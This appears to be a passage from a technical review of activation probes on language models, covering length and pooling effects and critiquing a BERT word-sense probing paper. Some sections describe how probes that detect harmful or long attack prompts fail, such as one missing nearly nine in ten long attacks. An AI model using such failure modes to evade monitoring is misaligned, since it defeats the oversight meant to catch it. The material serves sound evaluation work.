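A probe that reads only the last token does no pooling, so any effect of length has to come through that token's vector. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, trained such probes on Llama 2 7B. The model received a series of numbers as text. The probe read the last token's vectors from the top eight layers and predicted the range in which the model's next number would fall. To find the true range, they had the model generate 100 continuations of each series. A well-calibrated 90% interval contains 90% of the generated numbers.

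Piskorz and colleagues trained one probe on series of 10 to 20 numbers and another on series of 3 to 40, then tested both on series with fewer than 10 or more than 20 numbers. Both were reasonably well calibrated, but the probe with the narrower training range was slightly further from the intended coverage, especially at lengths far from that range.

Changing the data had a much clearer effect. On real series, such as births and airline passengers, the intervals that should have contained 90% of the model's numbers contained:

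- 88.5% when the probe had trained on other series from the same datasets
- 82.1% when it had trained on different real datasets
- 67.7% when it had trained only on artificial series

Piskorz and colleagues suspect that much of this loss came from differences in the size of the numbers, which ranged from thousandths to trillions. In this study, new content was a bigger problem than new lengths, but the lengths differed far less than in the Gemini study. The series only doubled, from 20 numbers to 40, while the Gemini inputs grew 90-fold, from 10,000 tokens to 900,000.

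### Language models keep track of length

A last-token probe can also use length as a clue, because language models represent how much text they have produced. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, had Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5 models shorten sentences and saved the models' vectors at every step. A small network then predicted how many tokens the model had generated so far. It explained 94 to 99% of the variation in this count from the output of the second layer's attention, for all but one combination of model and prompt. It still explained 60 to 92% from the output of the last layer.

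Moon and colleagues then tested whether Llama 2 13B uses this information. They took ten of the individual numbers in the second layer's attention output that best predicted the count and multiplied them by a constant during generation. In one example, a factor of −10 lengthened the summary from 7 words to 19, and a factor of 10 shortened it to 6. Doing the same to the ten least predictive numbers changed nothing. Newer models with a more compact form of attention responded clearly only after fine-tuning, so the evidence that they use these numbers is weaker.

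The study measured the number of tokens generated, not the length of the input. At the last token of an answer, this number is the answer's length. If wrong answers tend to be longer, a probe that predicts errors from that token can score well by using length.

Even small differences in length can matter. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested a probe for dubious claims about research methods on texts that averaged 379 and 384 tokens in one subject area. A probe that used only length reached an AUROC of 0.81 across the three areas. However, the original probe still averaged 0.79 on new areas after the researchers removed the linear effect of length from the vectors.

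### Short and long answers

Length is harder to separate from other influences when researchers compare existing datasets. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict how good a model's answers are. They used three datasets with short answers, averaging 2.1 words, and three with long answers, averaging 37.5 words. The short answers were all replies to questions, while the long ones were news summaries and answers to biomedical questions from the PubMedQA dataset.

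Each probe trained on 1,800 examples, either from the test dataset or from others. The score shows how much the remaining answers improve when one discards those the probe trusts least, from 0 for discarding at random to 1 for a perfect ranking. These are the results for one of the most robust probes, a small network that reads the average middle-layer vector of the answer's tokens in Llama 3.1 8B:

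| Training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

The scores for long answers fell nearly to chance when the training data came from other datasets. Stacey and colleagues point out that answer length depends on the task and dataset, and that a new task usually brings a new subject and level of difficulty. The drop therefore does not show that length itself keeps probes from transferring.

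A mismatch in length can't be the whole explanation, because the probe does only half as well on long answers even in the first row, where the training and test answers come from the same dataset.

If length mismatch were the main problem, probes trained only on summaries should have transferred better to PubMedQA than to the short-answer datasets. Two of the three sets of summaries average 21 and 54 words, closer to PubMedQA's 37 words than to the one to three words of the short answers. These probes scored 0.19 on PubMedQA, about half of the 0.39 reached by training on PubMedQA itself. On the short-answer datasets they scored 0.33 to 0.36, which is 49 to 63% of the same-dataset scores. The difference is small, since repeated training runs on a single dataset varied by about 0.10, but it gives no sign that similar lengths helped.

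The measure of answer quality mattered more. Most of the study used AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether an answer is consistent with a reference answer. The probe trained on nine other datasets scored 0.04 on PubMedQA with AlignScore and 0.32 when GPT-5 judged the same answers, so neither the probe nor answer length explains the difference. But the same change of measure lowered the score from 0.19 to 0.06 for the probe trained on a different task.

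Length may also have affected the quality measure. Some PubMedQA answers were a bare "yes" or "no", and these had low AlignScores, so a probe could improve its score by recognizing very short answers. Stacey and colleagues found that separating these answers from the others was not enough for a good score, so this can explain only part of the results.

Their comparison of pooling rules is consistent with less informative tokens diluting the signal in a mean. Across two models and three datasets, a probe on the mean of the answer's tokens averaged 0.58 when trained and tested on the same dataset, but only 0.33 when the mean also included the prompt's tokens. A probe on the mean of the prompt's tokens alone scored 0.23, so the prompt's vectors contain some information about how good the answer will be, but less than the answer's own vectors. Adding them to the mean therefore dilutes the stronger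 signal, especially if the answer has only two words. A probe on the last answer token alone did almost as well as one on the answer's mean on the same dataset (0.57), but much worse after training on a different task (0.09 compared with 0.25).

### Choosing a pooling rule, training lengths and length bands

The best pooling rule depends on how much of the passage contains evidence. If one token in ten scores 1 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.1 whether the passage has 20 tokens or 2,000. A longer passage dilutes the mean only if the number of tokens with evidence does not grow in proportion to its length.

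McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, studied a task where the evidence is spread widely across the input. They compared six pooling rules on Llama 3.3 70B for detecting conversations in which a lot is at stake, such as medical emergencies. Attention pooling, a similar weighted average and the mean did best, with only small differences between them. The maximum and the maximum over windows came close on one set of medical dialogues, where single words may have been enough. They suggest that judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation.

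For short, concentrated evidence in long passages, the maximum of the window averages is a better first choice, but the window has to fit the evidence. If revealing tokens score 1 and all others score 0, ten revealing tokens in a row give a ten-token window an average of 1. If they are 100 tokens apart, no ten-token window averages more than 0.1. Changing the pooling rule after training is risky. When Kramár and colleagues trained a probe with attention pooling and tested it with the maximum, it missed no long attacks but raised false alarms on 44% of harmless long prompts.

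Training passages should cover the range of lengths that the probe will have to handle, with similar lengths for both labels. Selecting matched passages from existing datasets can leave very few examples. When *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared mathematics problems with factual questions, strict matching on length left only 20. It is usually easier to place each request, harmful or harmless, in surrounding texts of several lengths and from several sources. All versions of a request must then be kept together in either the training data or the test data.

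If training on long passages takes too much compute, researchers can still use some long passages to choose the threshold, since this only requires running the trained probe. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds without any long prompts, so it is unclear how much a threshold suited to long prompts would have helped the mean and attention probes.

A single score for all lengths can hide a complete failure on long inputs. Suppose that 90% of attacks are short and 10% are long. With the error rates of the short-trained attention probe, the overall share of missed attacks would be

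0.9 × 10.0% + 0.1 × 87.9% = 17.8%

A reader who saw only this figure might think the probe was mediocre at every length, when it actually misses almost nine in ten long attacks. Studies should report missed cases and false alarms separately for each length band, at the threshold the probe will use in practice. The bands can widen with length, for example up to 1,000 tokens, 1,000 to 10,000, and 10,000 to 100,000.

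Reporting AUROC within each band is also useful, because AUROC does not depend on a threshold. If AUROC stays high in the longest band while the probe misses most cases, a new threshold may be enough. If AUROC also falls towards 0.5, the pooled score no longer separates the classes, and the probe needs a different pooling rule or longer training passages. For concentrated evidence, each band should also have separate results for evidence at the start, middle and end of the passage.

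## Judging a published result: word-sense probes on short templates and long sentences

The comparison of short and long sentences by Vijayakumar and colleagues combines most of the problems described so far, except pooling, which isn't an issue when a probe reads a single word's vector. They rightly warn against generalizing from short sentences to long ones, but their datasets differ in so many ways that we can't tell from the results whether length or position matters. The probe scores for short sentences are also based on about 12 test sentences.

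### Three vectors from each layer

Most probing studies use one vector per layer, the layer's final output. Vijayakumar and colleagues wanted to know where inside a layer the context changes a word's vector most. They therefore saved three vectors for the target word at each of the 12 layers of BERT base:

- the self-attention vector, a weighted mix of information from all tokens (768 numbers)
- the activation vector, from the middle of the small network that processes each token separately (3,072 numbers)
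- the output vector, which the layer passes on to the next one (768 numbers)

They first measured the cosine similarity between a word's vectors in two sentences that use it in different senses. They then trained linear probes to predict the sense, using logistic regression and a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between classes. With three vectors at each of 12 layers, they trained 36 probes of each type per dataset. They trained each probe on 80% of the sentences and tested it on the other 20%.

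### The three datasets

| Dataset | Sentences | Words | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Short | 58 | 29 | Sentences written for research, with the target second after "The" |
| Long, small | 228 | 114 | News and Wikipedia |
| Long, large | 34,879 (as listed) | 1,432 (as listed) | News and Wikipedia |

The short sentences, such as "The newspaper fired its editor in chief", come from Haber and Poesio's dataset. The six "newspaper" sentences in *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* average about six words. The dataset has 28 nouns with about three senses each and two sentences per sense, or roughly 168 sentences. Vijayakumar and colleagues used only two sentences per word and don't explain how they chose them or where their 29th word came from.

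The long sentences come from *CWIG3G2* (Yimam, Štajner and colleagues, 2017), a collection built to study which words readers find difficult. It draws on 100 news stories, 42 articles from the volunteer-written site WikiNews, and 500 Wikipedia sentences. *SeCoDa* (Strohmaier, Gooding and colleagues, 2020) later added dictionary senses to some of the words. The contexts of these words average 31.7 tokens, including punctuation.

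The listed size of the large dataset is doubtful. *A Report on the Complex Word Identification Shared Task 2018* (2018) reports 27,299 training, 3,328 development and 4,252 test items in the English difficulty data, which add up to exactly 34,879. These items have difficulty ratings, not sense labels. SeCoDa has sense labels for only 1,432 occurrences of 211 word forms, yet Vijayakumar and colleagues list 1,432 as the number of unique words. The figures 34,879 and 1,432 therefore seem to describe the source datasets rather than the combined one.

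If the senses were matched to individual occurrences, at most 1,432 examples can have a sense label. If they were matched by word alone, some sentences may have the wrong label. With a fifth of the examples as the test set and an accuracy of 75%, the margin of error would be about 1 point for 34,879 examples and about 5 points for 1,432.

### What the similarity figures show

For the short sentences, the average similarity between two senses of a word was 0.63 for self-attention vectors, 0.73 for activation vectors and 0.86 for output vectors. *Where exactly does contextualization in a PLM happen?*, an earlier paper by Vijayakumar, Ostermann and colleagues (2023), reports the same averages. It used only the short sentences, so these averages don't cover the long ones. In that paper, similarity fell towards the upper layers, was lowest at layer 9, and rose again at the end.

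In the long sentences, the three types of vector showed no such common trend, and in the lower layers the activation vectors were the least similar.

Vijayakumar and colleagues interpret low similarity as strong contextualization and conclude that contextualization is strongest in the self-attention vectors. But a residual connection adds earlier versions of the word's vector to the output vector, though not to the self-attention vector, and this makes the output vectors for two occurrences of the same word more alike. The gap in similarity between 0.63 and 0.86 could therefore come from BERT's architecture, even if both vectors contain the same information about sense.

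They also compared each vector with the word's input vector. The average similarity was 0.521 for output vectors and 0.008 for self-attention vectors. The low similarity for self-attention vectors is not evidence of strong contextualization either. Attention multiplies each token's vector by a learned matrix before mixing it with the others, so the result could point in an unrelated direction even if the word attended only to itself.

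Changing the wording can also lower similarity, even when the sense stays the same. *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity* reports similarities from BERT base's last layer for the same kind of short sentence. The similarity between two uses of a word averaged 0.91 when they had the same sense and 0.88 when they had different but related senses. Identical sentences would give 1, so three quarters of the drop to 0.88 occurs even without a change of sense. Vijayakumar and colleagues compared only different senses and did not subtract a random-pair baseline.

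Position could account for some of the difference in the lower layers. Vijayakumar and colleagues assume that a word's two vectors start out equal and then diverge. This is true of the short sentences, where the word is always in the same position. In the long sentences, BERT adds different position vectors to the two occurrences, so they already differ before the first layer. Position is easiest to recover from BERT's lowest layers, so a position effect would be expected to produce low similarity there. Vijayakumar and colleagues do not test this explanation.

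### Twelve test sentences

For the short sentences, both types of probe did best in the middle and upper layers. Vijayakumar and colleagues show the accuracies only in graphs, but the size of the test set limits how precise they can be. The test set is a fifth of the 58 sentences, which is 11.6, or 12 after rounding, so each test sentence changes the accuracy by 8.3 percentage points.

Suppose a probe gets 9 of the 12 right, an accuracy of 75%. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 43% to 95%. If there were only two equally common labels, random guessing would get at least 9 right about 7% of the time. Among 36 probes, that would happen two or three times on average.

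Comparing layers on the same test sentences is more precise than comparing two separate tests, but 12 sentences are still too few. If an upper layer gets every sentence right that a lower layer does, it must also get at least six more right for the difference to be significant in a two-sided sign test (six gives p = 0.03, five gives p = 0.06). With 12 sentences, that is a difference in accuracy of at least 50 percentage points.

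The agreement between logistic regression and the support vector machine adds little evidence that the result is reliable. Both are linear classifiers using the same vectors, so a few unusually easy or hard test sentences would affect both in the same way. A smooth curve across layers does not prove reliability either, because neighbouring layers have similar vectors.

On their own, the 12 test sentences can't establish that the upper layers have an advantage. The advantage is still plausible, because Zhao and colleagues found something similar with far more data when they probed BERT for broad classes of meaning.

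### Whether the test labels occur in training

The probes did very badly on the small set of long sentences, which has one sentence for each of two senses of 114 words, or 228 in total. If every sense has its own label, such as "capital (money)" and "capital (city)", each label occurs in only one sentence, so no label in the test set occurs in training. No probe could then classify any test sentence correctly, however clearly BERT represents the senses.

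The probes can succeed only if different words share labels. Vijayakumar and colleagues say that they used the senses as labels, but they give neither a list of labels nor their number. The caption of one graph refers to "Sense 1" and "Sense 2", which might mean that they numbered the senses of each word. The consequences would be very different:

| Labels | Example | Prospects on the 228 sentences |
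|---|---|---|
| Separate for each word | "capital (money)" | Accuracy must be zero |
| Shared categories | "type" for both "sort" and "strain" | Only shared labels can be learned |
| Numbers | "sense 1" for every word | The numbers have no common meaning across words |

SeCoDa does have some shared labels. "Sort" and "strain" can both have the label "type", and "appear" and "appeared" share the label "seem". Suppose that 100 of the 228 sentences share a label with exactly one other sentence, and that the remaining 128 have unique labels. In a random split, the other sentence with the same label is in the training set about 80% of the time. Even a perfect probe could then be right in only

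100/228 × 0.80 = 35%

of cases on average. Vijayakumar and colleagues would need to report this ceiling before anyone could interpret the low accuracy.

The short set has the same structure, with 58 sentences for 29 words. Its probes did better in some layers than in others, so some words in the set must have shared labels. If every label were unique, accuracy would be zero in every layer.

Haber and Poesio's design makes this easy because their nouns fall into ten types with recurring senses. "Lamb", "chicken", "pheasant" and "seagull", for example, can all mean an animal or its meat, so a probe can learn the distinction from three of these words and apply it to the fourth. The long sentences contain fewer such parallels, which could explain why the probes did better on the short set even if length and position had no effect.

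A random split causes another problem in both small sets. When one of a word's two sentences is in the test set, the other is in the training set about 80% of the time, with the opposite label. A probe that recognizes the word and repeats its training label will get the test sentence wrong. Keeping both sentences on the same side of the split avoids this.

### Flat results on the large set

On the large set, both probes had similar accuracies for all three types of vector at all layers. Vijayakumar and colleagues suggest that the number of examples and the unequal frequency of the senses hid any differences.

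Unequal sense frequency is a convincing explanation for the flat curve. In SeCoDa, 12 of the 13 examples of "account" have the same label, because they refer to online accounts. A probe that recognizes the word and always gives this label would be right 92% of the time without using the context. BERT's vectors identify the word at every layer, so this shortcut would produce a flat curve. The paper doesn't report the simple baseline of always choosing each word's most common sense in the training data.

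Near-duplicate sentences may also have raised the scores. SeCoDa includes the same remark by Barack Obama from two news reports, each time as an example of "abroad". A random split can put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set.

### Other differences between the datasets

Length and position are only two of the many differences between the short and long sentences:

| | Short sentences | Long sentences |
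|---|---|---|
| Source and domain | Written by researchers | News and Wikipedia |
| Target words | Nouns, always the subject | Several parts of speech and grammatical roles |
| Senses available | About three per noun | 4.7 per word on average |
| Relation between senses | Mostly close, in recurring types | Close or unrelated |
| Examples per sense | One | One in the small set, varying numbers in the large one |
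| Label balance | Two sentences per word | The same in the small set, uneven in the large one |
| Side of the cue | Always right of the target | Either side |
| Source of the labels | Sentences written to fit a sense | Annotators' choices |

Some of these differences should make the long sentences harder. Any two of SeCoDa's annotators chose the same sense 82% of the time, so Strohmaier and colleagues' labels are not perfectly consistent. Even a probe that decoded BERT's vectors correctly would sometimes disagree with the labels. But the annotators disagreed too rarely for this to explain a near-complete failure.

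Other differences should make the long sentences easier. On a scale from 0 to 1, human raters gave the related senses in Haber and Poesio's data an average similarity of 0.73, compared with 0.17 for unrelated meanings. The long sentences include pairs such as "capital" as money and as a city, which should be easier to tell apart than "newspaper" as a company and as an object. Whether the cue comes before or after the word should matter little for BERT.

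### The explanations in the paper

Vijayakumar and colleagues offer several explanations for the poor results on long sentences, without claiming to know which is correct. One is that linear probes may be too simple to recover a word's sense from a longer context. This is possible, but a more complex probe would not help if the test labels never occurred in training.

Another possible explanation is that BERT learned from books while the test sentences come from news. But BERT was also trained on English Wikipedia, which is the source of some of the long sentences. The short sentences don't come from books either.

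The paper also mentions anisotropy, the tendency of all vectors to point in similar directions. The same model produced the vectors for both kinds of sentence, so anisotropy alone can't explain why the probes did well on one and badly on the other.

They acknowledge that they tested only BERT base and linear probes and did not control for grammatical structure, and they suggest that domain and text complexity may have affected the similarity results. In the conclusion, they call the probe results on both sets of long sentences inconclusive. This is more careful than the introduction, where they write that the findings indicate an influence of context size.

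### Which claims stand

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| In short sentences, a word's vectors become less alike towards the upper layers | Stands | Agrees with Ethayarajh's results, but part of the change is unrelated to sense |
| The long sentences do not show the same pattern | Stands for these datasets | The similarity curves differ |
| Length or position causes the difference | Undecided | Source, words, senses and grammar also differ |
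| Context has its strongest effect in self-attention | Undecided | Residual connections make output vectors more alike |
| In short sentences, the middle and upper layers contain the most information about sense | Plausible but undecided | About 12 test sentences |
| BERT represents senses poorly in long sentences | Undecided | The labels may have made the task impossible |

The warning against generalizing from the short sentences still holds because it depends only on the second claim. A researcher who finds a pattern in six-word sentences with the target word in second position has no grounds to expect the same pattern in news text, whatever the reason for the difference.

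### A rerun that would separate length from position

Vijayakumar and colleagues planned to study fine-tuning and added context next, using the long sentences. No one seems to have published a follow-up that separates length from position in these data.

The researchers could first test for an effect of position using the existing small set of long sentences. It contains 114 pairs, and the difference in the word's position between the two sentences varies from pair to pair. They could test at each layer whether similarity falls as this difference grows, while holding the average length of the two sentences constant. With this many pairs, a correlation beyond about ±0.18 would be statistically significant. The test could show only an association, because the sentences also differ in grammar and content.

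A proper test would take all 168 or so short sentences and apply the crossed design, with neutral text added before the sentence, after it, on both sides, or not at all. This gives about 670 inputs, which BERT base can process in minutes. The words, senses, cues and labels stay the same, so they can't cause a difference between versions.

The researchers should compare the similarity of different-sense pairs with that of same-sense pairs, which this dataset provides for every noun. If added text lowers both similarities equally, it has changed the vectors without making the senses easier or harder to distinguish.

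The probes should use labels that several nouns share, and each test should hold out all sentences with one noun. A probe tested on "lamb" would then have learned the difference between animal and meat from "chicken", "pheasant" and "seagull". Repeating this for every noun tests all 168 sentences in each version instead of 12. At 75% accuracy, the margin of error would be about 7 points if the sentences were independent, and somewhat more in practice because each noun appears several times.

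If the upper layers lose their advantage when text is added after the sentence, length is enough to remove it. If they lose it only when text is added before the sentence, the cause is the target word's position or its left context. If they keep it in all four versions, the original difference more likely came from the source of the sentences, the choice of senses or the labels.
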